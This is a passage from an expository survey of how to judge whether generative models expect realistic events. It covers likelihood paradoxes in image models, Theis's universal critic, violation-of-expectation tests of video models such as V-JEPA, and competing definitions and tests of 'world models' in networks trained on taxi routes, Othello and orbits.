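*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) starts from the fact that the models never generate pictures of the unfamiliar kind. The density around such pictures can be high, but the region they occupy is so thin that its total probability is negligible. The same reasoning applied to the example of the 1,000 traits, and here the pictures of house numbers are the ones near the centre. A model's samples are therefore a better guide to which images it expects than a ranking by density.

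Later image generators have the same property. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, towards their regions of highest probability density. The results were blank pictures, cartoons or blurred photographs, depending on how much noise remained when the steering began, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image raised its likelihood. On one collection, the likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, so a high likelihood mostly meant a simple picture.

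### What would make an image realistic

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a fix, which is to test whether an image's likelihood is close to the likelihoods the model usually gives, rather than whether it is high. This test caught the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

Theis argues that typicality is necessary for realism but not enough. If a coin is fair, every sequence of ten tosses has a surprisal of 10 bits, which is also the entropy of ten tosses. Ten tails in a row are therefore as typical as any other result, and a typicality test can't reject them. For an image that should look like random noise, the test checks little more than the contrast. Theis thinks probability and typicality both fail because they describe what to expect if an image came from a distribution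 P, when the question is whether the image came from P.

To answer that question, Theis proposes a measure from the mathematical theory of randomness:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

The first term is the surprisal of x under P. K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x. Mathematicians call U the randomness deficiency, and Theis calls it a universal critic. A high U means x has a much shorter description than a sample from P should have.

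For example, suppose P is the distribution for a running clock, and someone presents 27 pictures that all show exactly 10:10. Each reading has a surprisal of 9.5 bits, so the whole list has about 256 bits, like any other list of 27 times. But a program that produces this list can state the time once and repeat it. If that takes 60 bits, U is at least 196. A list of unrelated times usually has no program shorter than one that spells them all out, so U is close to 0. Fewer than one random list in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits, so a value of 196 rules out a running clock for all practical purposes.

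The critic is universal because of another way to write K. Apart from a constant, K(x) equals −log₂ S(x), where S is a weighted mixture of all the distributions that a computer program can define. U therefore compares P with every computable alternative at once. If Q is one of those alternatives and π is its weight in the mixture, then

U(x) ≥ log₂ Q(x) − log₂ P(x) − log₂(1/π)

The first two terms on the right are the evidence that a test designed to detect Q would find. The last is a fixed penalty, which is small when Q is simple to describe. "Always a blank image" is very simple, so the critic rejects blank images, which a test based on likelihood would accept because their likelihood is high. As the number of samples from the same source grows, the penalty per sample becomes negligible and the average score approaches the KL divergence from the source to P. The critic correctly accepts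 a picture copied from the training data, because nothing about it is unrealistic.

No program can compute U exactly. Finding K(x) would require running every shorter program to see whether it outputs x, but some programs never stop, and there is no general way to tell which ones will. Any file compressor still gives an upper limit on K, since a compressed file together with its decompressor is a program that outputs x. The critic is also useful in proofs. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) shows that compressed data can satisfy the universal critic, and infers that it can then satisfy any weaker critic, including a human observer.

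Even an exact value of U would not separate the unlikely from the impossible, because realism in Theis's sense is relative to P. A handwritten digit is realistic among handwritten digits but not among landscape photographs, and a dragon is realistic among fantasy stories. The critic would score a sentence by whether it is the kind of thing people write, and people often write about things that can't happen.

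### Tests that work better

Matched pairs remove many of the problems. If two sentences differ in one word, length hardly matters, and the remaining influences are few enough to control. Some pairs use the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Researchers build matched pairs of video clips in the same way. The results of Michaelov and colleagues show that researchers must vary relatedness separately from possibility, because an experiment with only doctors and stamps would have given the models nearly perfect scores.

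A second context can help to separate the two influences. Here are invented surprisals, in bits, for two words in two sentences about a car:

| Context | "brake" | "explorer" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car was given a parking ticket by the ... | 11 | 13 | −2 |
| Next to the car, the mechanic pointed at the ... | 6 | 12 | −6 |

The model gives the impossible event a higher probability in the first sentence, but this may partly be because "brake" is a common word that goes with cars. The second row estimates that effect, since one can point at either a brake or an explorer. Relative to this baseline, "brake" loses 4 bits in the sentence where it is impossible. A researcher would need many baseline sentences, because a mechanic may also have particular reasons to point at brakes.

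Comparison with a second model works for images as well as text. One calculates the ratio of the densities of x under the two models. Le Lan and Dinh point out that this ratio doesn't depend on the scale, because changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor. If a second help desk has an average wait of two hours, the density at 0.1 hours is 1.9 times as high for the first desk as for the second, on both the ordinary and the logarithmic scale.

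A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers a surprisal of 2.389 bits per colour value, while one trained on house numbers gave them 2.057. The comparison therefore favours the right source by about 1,000 bits per picture. Where no suitable second model exists, a compressor can take its place. Theis cites Serrà and colleagues (2020), who applied a rough version of the universal critic by subtracting the size of the compressed PNG file from the model's surprisal. They found that the failure on unfamiliar images virtually disappeared.

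A ratio can also show which images belong to a category. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) ranked photographs by a score that combines their density given a category with their density in general. The top pictures of hammerhead sharks had simple compositions when the weight ω was low, and included more complex scenes and features representative of the category when it was higher. The analysis was exploratory, but its results fit the idea that dividing by a general density removes some of the advantage of simple pictures.

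The answer always depends on the second distribution. Comparing photographs with house numbers can show which of the two a picture resembles, but not whether it shows something impossible. For sentences, one could compare the probabilities the same model gives in two contexts, such as a news report and an account of a dream. Common words should gain little probability from the change of context, whereas impossible events should be much less probable in the news report. None of the experiments described here used this test, so a researcher should first try it on pairs with known answers, such as "guest" and "medication".

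The simplest approach is to ask people and models how likely an event is and, as a separate question, whether it could happen at all. The answers to the second question should be compared as proportions, because people disagree about whether some events are possible. For example, 53% of people say that someone could stay awake for 5 days, so a model that is certain either way doesn't share their expectations.

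## Testing expectations about physical events in video

Developmental psychologists use the violation-of-expectation method to study what infants, who can't yet answer questions, expect of physical events. They show infants two similar scenes, one of which breaks a physical rule, and time how long the infants look at each. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the other side in one scene, but never reappears in the other. Infants look longer at many events that adults find surprising, such as an object floating in mid-air, and many psychologists take this as a sign that the infants expected something else. Researchers can also use the method on video models, because it requires only some measure of surprise.

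*Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes a still-heated debate over why infants look longer at events that break a physical rule. They may be responding to a visual feature of the scene rather than to the broken rule, or they may want to explore and explain the event. To reduce the first problem, psychologists show infants similar scenes beforehand, until they are no longer new. This doesn't always work. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, some infants saw an object change its identity and others only saw something new. Both groups looked longer than before, with no significant difference between them. Infants who saw the object change also looked at other people more often than before, so a second measure of behaviour can help. This second measure doesn't rule out the wish to explore, though an infant who wants an explanation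 has presumably noticed something unexpected.

### Measuring surprise in a model

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the method to V-JEPA, a model trained on ordinary videos to fill in hidden parts. V-JEPA doesn't fill in the pixels. One network, the encoder, turns video into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise its content, and a second network predicts the features of the hidden part. The test goes like this:

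1. Take two clips that match except that one breaks a physical principle.
2. Show the model the first few frames of a short window, usually 16 frames long, and have it predict the features of the rest.
3. Encode the frames that actually followed, and add up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual features. This prediction error is the model's surprise.
4. Move the window along by two frames, repeat to the end of the clip, and average the errors.
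5. Count the pair as correct if the impossible clip has the higher average. Guessing would score 50%.

Matching possible and impossible clips matters because their errors differ so little. In tests of object permanence, the principle that things don't vanish, the average error was 0.57 for impossible clips (standard deviation 0.012) and 0.56 for possible ones (standard deviation 0.016). A busy but possible scene can easily have a higher error than a simple impossible one.

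V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in a benchmark called IntPhys, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. VideoMAEv2, a similar model that fills in pixels, did little better than untrained networks, as did two language models that accept video. V-JEPA didn't need much variety in its training videos, since a version trained on only 128 hours of unique footage still scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys.

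Some benchmarks contain visual clues that can raise a model's score without any knowledge of physics, so Garrido and colleagues also tested 20 networks with random weights. These networks scored about 51% on IntPhys but 58% on the GRASP clips about whether a platform supports an object. V-JEPA scored 98% on those clips, so the clues don't explain its success there. But training did not significantly improve its scores on GRASP's tests of collision, solidity and colour constancy. There is much better evidence that V-JEPA learns that objects continue to exist than that it learns how they affect one another.

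The GRASP result also depends on the settings. For each property, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of frames shown to the model that gave the highest score. They report that using two frames for every property made little difference, but when *Time-JEPA* (2026) did this with the original V-JEPA, it scored only 50.7%. Garrido and colleagues had retrained V-JEPA with a different way of encoding positions, which may explain part of the gap. Until someone tests both versions side by side, the 66% is best treated as what V-JEPA can reach under favourable settings.

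### Four clips instead of two

On a private set of IntPhys clips, V-JEPA did at least as well as people on every property, so the benchmark had become too easy to separate them. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, built a harder one with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Each scene has four clips, as in this example of a ball rolling down a path:

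| | Ball goes straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the way | Impossible | Possible |
| No brick | Possible | Impossible |

Suppose a model's error is higher whenever a ball changes course, whether or not there is a brick. The model will get the second row right and the first row wrong, so it will score 50%. If the test had only the second row, it would score 100%.

Three people judged each of the 1,416 clips. They first watched ten clips in which everything behaved normally, then rated others from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible), and the majority decided. The table compares their accuracy with that of several models:

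| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

The models had some advantages over people. Bordes and colleagues report each model's best result from several settings, and V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos had two clips to compare, whereas people judged one at a time. But the clips last about ten seconds, and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at once. It may fail because it no longer has any record of the hidden object, rather than because it expects hidden objects to vanish, and the benchmark results don't show which explanation is right.

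The highest scores in 2026 came from a method that measures how smoothly image features change from frame to frame, rather than predicting video. *GEOPHYS* (Internò, Pondaven and colleagues, 2026) encoded each frame separately with four image encoders that had never been trained on video, on the theory that impossible events make the changes jerky. Each encoder alone was right on 59% to 62% of the IntPhys 2 pairs, slightly better than V-JEPA 2. A majority vote reached 77.5%, and using the most confident encoder's answer for each pair reached 93.3%, close to people's accuracy.

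The gain from combining the encoders is surprisingly large. Four independent judges who are each right 60% of the time would reach only about 65% by majority vote (with ties broken at random), so the encoders' mistakes must complement one another unusually well. Internò and colleagues say they don't think the encoders represent physics. The smoothness measures are the same when a clip runs backwards, so they couldn't distinguish a glass shattering from it reassembling itself. A method can therefore come close to the human score on this benchmark without having anything like human expectations.

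### Whether the error follows the physics

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) uses the four-clip design to find out what V-JEPA 2's error responds to. The rendered clips show a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stopping at the height of the platform or continuing to fall. Stopping over the gap and falling through the platform are the two impossible outcomes.

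V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, both over the gap, where stopping was impossible, and on the platform, where it was possible. On the platform, the impossible event therefore produced the lower error. Hristov and colleagues then used separate clips to choose a single error cut-off above which an event would count as impossible. This cut-off classified 53.9% of the new clips correctly, and it wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible ones, including every ball that came to rest on the platform. The test covers only one kind of physical event, though a very basic one.

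A model's prediction error can also depend on appearance. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a paper on a small model that predicts the results of actions, reports higher errors when objects suddenly jump to another place. Hristov and colleagues found that the same model's error also rises when an object changes colour, sometimes by more than when they gave the model the wrong action. A sudden change of colour is arguably a physical violation itself, so they also tinted clips from start to finish. This lowered V-JEPA 2's error, although the physics had not changed.

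A model's surprise can also come from a part of the video other than the violation. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation becomes visible, and compared the model's prediction error there with its error over the whole clip. They tested a small V-JEPA model early in its training on footage from cameras worn by young children. The two measures differed on 43 of 150 pairs. For 19 of these, only the whole-clip measure was right, so the extra error that decided the pair came from outside the marked area. Neither measure beat guessing overall (44% for the whole clip and 47% for the marked area), but the same problem appeared in a model that scored better. Its accuracy on continuous motion fell from about 80% to 54% when Xu and Cai counted only the marked area.

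Infant research has a similar difficulty. Xu and Cai cite work by Yeung and colleagues (2016) in which infants' total looking time didn't show a sensitivity to unexpected events, but where they looked did.

Other controls test whether a model's features contain information that still images don't. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) trained a classifier on V-JEPA 2's features to recognise impossible clips in IntPhys 2. The classifier scored 78%. Its score fell by 24 points when the frames were shuffled and by 61 points when it had only one frame, so the information must depend partly on how the scene changes. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, and Hristov and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2's own error can fail to reflect physical information that a classifier can extract.

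Testing random networks can detect clues that need no training. The four-clip design keeps a model from succeeding through a general preference for one kind of motion, and marking the violation shows whether the error is in the right place. None of the studies applies all three controls to the same model and clips. Smoothness remains a possible shortcut even with four clips, as the image encoders show.

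### Likelihood in video generators

Video diffusion models allow a test closer to probability. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, rendered matched clips of 12 kinds of scene, including colliding balls, draped cloth, running taps and moving shadows. They added the same noise to both clips and measured how well the model could identify that noise. A lower error, or loss, stands in for a higher likelihood, because for a clip x

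loss(x) ≥ −log p(x) + constant

Yuan and colleagues treat a lower loss as equivalent to a higher likelihood, but the inequality doesn't guarantee this. One clip's loss may be close to the limit and the other's far above it, so the clip with the lower loss could be the less likely one.

The 12 models rated the impossible clip at least as likely as the possible one in 43.6% to 60.8% of comparisons. Guessing would give 50%. Larger models generally did better, but error rates varied widely between scenes. The larger Wan2.1 model was wrong in 13.3% of comparisons for a pendulum and 64.0% for a river. Mochi was wrong in 84.4% for an object hitting a pyramid. Ignorance of such collisions should lead to errors only about half the time, so something else must have raised the likelihood of the impossible clips. Yuan and colleagues suspect that these clips were visually easier to model, much as plain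 images get a high likelihood for reasons unrelated to realism.

The two clips in each pair had the same lighting, textures and camera, and rewording the prompt made little difference to the results. But the movement can still be simpler or smoother in one clip than in the other. The four image encoders in *GEOPHYS* each got 78% to 81% of the pairs right, far above the best video generator, so a future model could do well here by responding to smoothness. A four-clip version would be a stronger test. The method also needs access to the loss, which developers of closed models don't usually provide, so these results can't establish how the leading video generators of late 2026 would do.

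### Ranking clips and generating them

A model can rank possible clips above impossible ones and still generate impossible events. If each new frame has a 1% chance of introducing an impossible event, a 60-frame video has a 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%, chance of containing at least one. The same model could still give the possible clip a higher likelihood in every matched pair.

Yuan and colleagues checked whether models that were better at ranking clips by likelihood also generated more plausible videos. Each model generated 120 videos of the same kinds of scene, and people rated their physics from 1 to 5. The models' rankings by these ratings and by likelihood had a correlation of 0.44 (Kendall's τ). Ignoring ties, this means that in about 72% of pairs of models, the one that ranked clips better also generated the more plausible videos. The relationship is uncertain because there were only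 12 models, but it isn't just a matter of picture quality, since the likelihood scores had almost no correlation with how attractive the videos were (−0.05).

A generator may also contain information that its videos don't reflect. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran three diffusion models backwards from finished clips and trained classifiers on their internal states. For the smallest model, WAN-1.3B, the classifiers reached 81.3% on IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.4% for V-JEPA 2. Classifiers trained on the compressed video that the models take as input reached only 50%, so the models' processing had made the difference between plausible and implausible clips accessible. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) used similar information to get more plausible videos without retraining the generator. It started several videos at once and dropped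 those whose internal states looked implausible.

Choosing among finished videos also works. Internò and colleagues used the generator MAGI-1 to continue each real clip 16 times, then scored the continuations against what really happened. MAGI-1 ordinarily scored 50.0. Choosing by V-JEPA 2's prediction error raised the score to 62.3, and choosing by smoothness raised it to 64.5, while the best possible choice would have given 72.9. So V-JEPA 2's error is useful for choosing between videos, even though it fails as a general test of what is possible.

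The bad videos are still evidence of what the generator expects. If 45% of its unadjusted samples contain an impossible event, its learned distribution gives such events a probability of 45%, however well it ranks matched pairs. To measure this probability, a researcher would have to turn off any adjustments to the sampling and count the videos that contain impossible events.

### Surprise without a probability

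A diffusion model learns a distribution over videos, although its likelihoods are hard to calculate. V-JEPA instead predicts a single set of features, and its error is a distance from that prediction, so an error of 0.57 doesn't correspond to any particular probability. VideoMAEv2 predicts pixels, but its error is also only a distance because it too makes a single prediction.

One can turn the distance into a probability density by adding an assumption. *VJEPA* (2026), which proposes a probabilistic version of the model, shows how this works for squared error. If the actual features z follow a bell curve of fixed width σ around the prediction ẑ, then

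−log p(z) = ‖z − ẑ‖² / 2σ² + constant

The squared error then ranks outcomes exactly as surprisal would. Changing the width σ changes the outcomes' probabilities but not their ranking. One outcome might be half as likely as another at one width, and a thousandth as likely at a smaller width. The original model's prediction doesn't determine which width is right.

A fixed width also fails when there are several possible outcomes. Suppose a ball reaches a fork and goes left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time, and its final position is −1 for left and +1 for right, with a solid wall at 0. V-JEPA's training minimises absolute error, so the best single prediction is −1. Going right then has an error of 2, but passing through the wall has an error of only 1, so the impossible outcome is less surprising than an ordinary one. Real features are more complicated than a position, and the point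 between two outcomes may not correspond to any picture. A distribution could give left, right and the wall probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. *VJEPA* addresses the limitation of a fixed width by having the model learn how uncertain its prediction is.

Even then, the density would be over features, not videos. The encoder discards detail, so two different clips can have the same features. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) describes a measure called JEPA-SCORE, which may offer another way to get a density over observations. It estimates how common an image is from how strongly the encoder's output responds to tiny changes in the image. This suggests that an encoder can contain information about density even though it doesn't output one. However, JEPA-SCORE is different from the prediction error, and it doesn't give the probability of what happens next in a video.

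Psychologists credit infants with expectations without first establishing that they have learned a probability distribution, and it would be odd to hold models to a stricter standard. A system that predicts what comes next and registers how far the result departs from its prediction has an expectation in an ordinary sense. This counts against the view that a learned distribution is necessary for having expectations, though one may still be sufficient. V-JEPA 2 is an imperfect example of such a system because its errors often follow something other than the physics, but the argument requires only that such a system be possible.

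V-JEPA doesn't give probabilities for different outcomes, such as the chance that a ball goes left, so its predictions can't be compared with people's in the way that expectations about height can. Researchers can still compare its judgments with people's clip by clip, and they should, because overall accuracy can mislead. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) tested predictions about whether objects would touch, with about 100 people judging each scene. V-JEPA 2 was right 73.2% of the time and people 74.2%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.91 among people but only 0.48 between the model and people.

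## Deciding whether the distribution is a world model

People who call a learned distribution a world model and people who deny that it is one may not disagree about any fact. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, recall heated conversations in which it wasn't clear what anyone was arguing about. Most uses of the term have one of three meanings:

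| Meaning of "world model" | What counts | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A distribution over observations | Any language model or video generator that predicts its data well, and even a giant table of probabilities | V-JEPA, which gives no probabilities for observations |
| A model of how actions change the state of the world | A robot's simulator, or a program that predicts the result of each move in a game | A video generator that can't take an action as input |
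| An internal state that stands for the world and affects the output | A single neuron that follows the mood of a text | A table of probabilities, however accurate |

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives one of the broadest definitions of a world model, which covers any learned representation that captures something about an environment and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Passive predictors of text or video can therefore count. *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter definition, in which a world model takes a state s and an action a, and simulates the next state s′ by drawing it from p(s′ | s, a).

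Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *World Models* that in one branch of reinforcement learning, "world model" often means a prediction of both the next state and the reward. They also describe MuZero, a game-playing system that predicts only what matters for planning. MuZero models the effects of actions without giving a distribution over observations. Language models are a borderline case because text is full of actions and their consequences, and Zhu points out that a model may learn about both by predicting the text.

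Other definitions would exclude most language models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, and requires it to handle every kind of sensory data. A model trained only on text does not meet this definition, even if its predictions are perfect. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) quotes Gary Marcus, a critic of large language models, who wants a world model to have persistent, stable and updatable representations of particular things.

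A distribution over observations is enough to compare expectations about the height of the next adult. The stronger meanings of "world model" matter when someone wants to know whether the model's expectations are consistent with each other, or what it expects to happen if somebody intervenes.

### An internal state that stands for the world

Li and colleagues set out to make the third meaning precise enough to test. Their definition can be applied to a language model that reads "The stranger ducked under the doorway" and continues the story:

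1. Call the stranger and the doorway the world, W. Someone observes them and writes a text, X. Call this step α.
2. Split the network in two. The first part, f₁, turns the text into activations, Z. The second part, f₂, turns the activations into an output, Y, which here consists of probabilities for the next token.
3. Choose a simplified picture of the world, M, such as the stranger's height, and a simple rule φ for getting M from W. Here the rule is to measure the stranger.
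4. Look for a simple function g, such as a weighted sum, that calculates M from the activations.
5. The activations contain a world model if the two routes to M agree, at least approximately:

g(f₁(α(W))) = φ(W)

The functions have to be simple because a complicated enough g could compute the height by itself, so its success would be little evidence about the network. Some trivial cases still meet the definition, so Li and colleagues add further conditions.

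A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can get M directly from the input. If a weighted sum of word counts predicts height just as well, because "ducked" tends to appear in text about tall people, the world model isn't learned. Earlier research found that weighted sums of a language model's activations give the locations of places. Li and colleagues don't accept this as proof of a learned map, because counts of which words occur together already contain some geography.

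It is *emergent* only if no equally simple function can compute M from the output. A network that has just been asked for the stranger's height must represent that height somewhere, so finding it there is unsurprising.

The model is *causal* if M determines some aspect of the output. For example, Radford and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found one neuron that tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative text when they fixed this neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. In the stranger's case, one could raise the height encoded in the activations and check whether the network now writes that he can reach the top shelf. The model would be causally complete if M determined the whole output, but Li and colleagues think this is unlikely for anything like ChatGPT.

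Finally, a world model can be *local*, meaning it works only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect this is the most we can hope for from a general-purpose system.

The definition requires strong evidence, but the content can be as simple as one number that follows a reviewer's mood. It leaves out the effects of actions and doesn't specify how close the agreement has to be. A network can meet the definition and still rely partly on crude shortcuts. Li and colleagues mention one trained on the board game Othello that represents the board internally but also uses brittle rules of thumb. The direction in activation space that separates impossible events from improbable ones, described earlier, can be read out simply, but the evidence that it affects the output is preliminary.

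### A lookup table and a simulator

A simulator could work out what is happening in a story and predict the next token from that. A table could store the simulator's probabilities for every possible text up to some maximum length. The two would give identical probabilities for those texts, so no test of these probabilities could tell them apart. If a world model is a distribution over observations, both have one. Under Li and colleagues' definition, only the simulator could have one. They give a similar example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves.

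Worden considers a program that multiplies by looking up its answers in a table of unknown origin, and concludes that passing 120 tests shows only that it works for those 120 cases. But we trust a pocket calculator on untested numbers because we have a theory of how it multiplies.

Someone might object that nobody could build such a table for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A table compiled from the training texts would lack most new texts of that length. A model that does well on new texts must therefore have learned some regularity in its data, and the objector would conclude that it simulates the world.

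An experiment with taxi routes can test this reply. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained language-model-style networks on sequences that gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" and "east". A network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of the test pairs of origin and destination, none of which appeared in the training routes. A table of the training routes would have found none of these routes, so the network had learned more than a list.

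A better table would store only the next turn for each pair of current intersection and destination. It would have about 21 million entries of 3 bits each, or 8 megabytes, which is much smaller than the network with its 89 million parameters. But filling in this table from the training routes requires knowing where each turn leads, which means knowing the map.

The weak step in the reply is inferring that a system must be a simulator because it is not a table. It could also succeed on new cases through a shortcut that is neither. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players keep dropping disks until the board is full. A program that gives every column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

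### An impossible map of Manhattan

To detect such shortcuts, Vafa and colleagues look further ahead than the next move. They prove that a model has recovered the rules if the moves to which it gives some probability are exactly the legal ones in every position. Being nearly right about the next move, however, doesn't mean that the model has nearly recovered the rules. They therefore use two tests, in which a model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%:

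- **Compression.** Take two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. The legal ways to continue are the same, so the model should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** Take two routes that lead to different situations. Some continuations are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these differences that the model finds, and precision is the share of the differences it finds that are real.

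They also tested detours, by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal turns and checking whether it still completed a valid route.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid routes with 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes in varying traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
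| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

Replacing 1% of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the network trained on shortest routes, even though all three networks look almost perfect when tested only on the next turn.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. Even the random-walk network's routes required streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the network's mistakes.

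The same contrast appeared in Othello. A network trained on artificial games scored 0.98 on compression, and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. GPT-4 solved every small seating puzzle it was given but scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often judged the same new statement differently after two equivalent sets of clues. These language models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

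The compression test is very strict and may make the networks look worse than they are, because a single disagreement in 30 sampled continuations counts as failure. If each continuation has 40 turns and the disagreements are independent, a disagreement on one turn in 1,700 is enough to produce the random-walk network's score of 0.50.

The 1% threshold also fails to separate illegal moves from legal moves that people rarely make. A perfect predictor of championship games should give a terrible but legal move a probability below 1%, and the test would then count that move as one the model rules out as illegal. Likewise, a perfect predictor of shortest routes should reject a legal turn that leads away from the destination. Networks trained on random moves don't have this problem, which may explain part of their advantage. The detour results are harder to explain this way, because the networks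 went on to make illegal turns. No shortest route contains a pointless detour, so the training data didn't show what should follow one, but someone with a map would still have found a legal route.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how a trained network handles a new task. They trained it further on a small set of examples whose answers depend only on the state of the world. For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1. If the network relies on the board, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and often different answers for games that reach different boards.

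A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was trained to predict moves in Othello games. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. Without that training, the same network scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves hadn't helped. Four other types of network improved on the first score but got worse on the second. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong board, but the legal moves on that board were exactly right. The network had kept the information needed to predict the next move but lost some other information about the board.

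In their best-known test, Vafa and colleagues trained a network of 109 million parameters on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The network predicted the forces in our own solar system poorly, although it had seen 1% of the true values. They also used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's forces in five other samples of solar systems. The program found a different formula for each sample, and all five were wrong. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered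 Newton's law every time.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so two neighbouring positions began training as unrelated symbols. After training, a weighted sum of the numbers representing each token recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a network can hardly calculate the force between planets without accurate positions for them.

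Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates and adding some noise to the past positions. The result depended on how many positions the network could see:

| Positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the network in the first row Newtonian, because it represents forces, and the one in the second row Keplerian, after the astronomer who found that planets move in ellipses. The Keplerian network made better predictions, even though the Newtonian one represents gravity better. This is an example of underdetermination, since two networks can learn the same orbits with different internal representations.

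The result only partly explains the original failure. Liu and colleagues measured what weighted sums of the activations could recover, but they didn't change the activations to see whether the predictions changed too, and they didn't repeat the test of adapting to new tasks. Their sun also had the same pull in every system, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas the masses varied in the earlier experiment.

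### Seeing and doing

A network that fits ellipses and one that calculates forces can make the same predictions for every undisturbed orbit. Their predictions will differ if a rocket engine starts pushing the planet, because the old ellipse no longer applies. So even in a very small world, a network can predict well from passive observation and still be wrong about what happens after an intervention.

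Suppose that 100 pupils differ in only two ways:

| | Tall | Not tall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays basketball | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Doesn't play | 12 | 76 | 88 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Two different worlds could produce the table above. In one, height affects who plays basketball. There, 20% of pupils are tall, and 40% of them play, compared with 5% of other pupils. In the other, basketball makes pupils grow. There, 12% of pupils play, and two thirds of players become tall, compared with 14% of other pupils.

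If we *see* that a pupil plays basketball, the probability that the pupil is tall is 8/12, or 67%, in both worlds. If the school instead *makes* a randomly chosen pupil play, the probability is 67% in the world where basketball makes pupils grow, but still 20% in the world where height affects who plays, because making pupils play there doesn't change their height. The table doesn't determine which answer is right, so learning it perfectly isn't enough for a model to answer correctly, and observing a million more pupils in the same way wouldn't help.

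Adding actions to the model doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the training records come from pupils who chose whether to play, a model of p(tall | plays) will give 67% and may treat that figure as the effect of playing. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* therefore calls for a model that predicts how the environment changes under intervention as well as how observations vary together. Such a model needs data that include interventions, or some other basis for preferring one causal structure.

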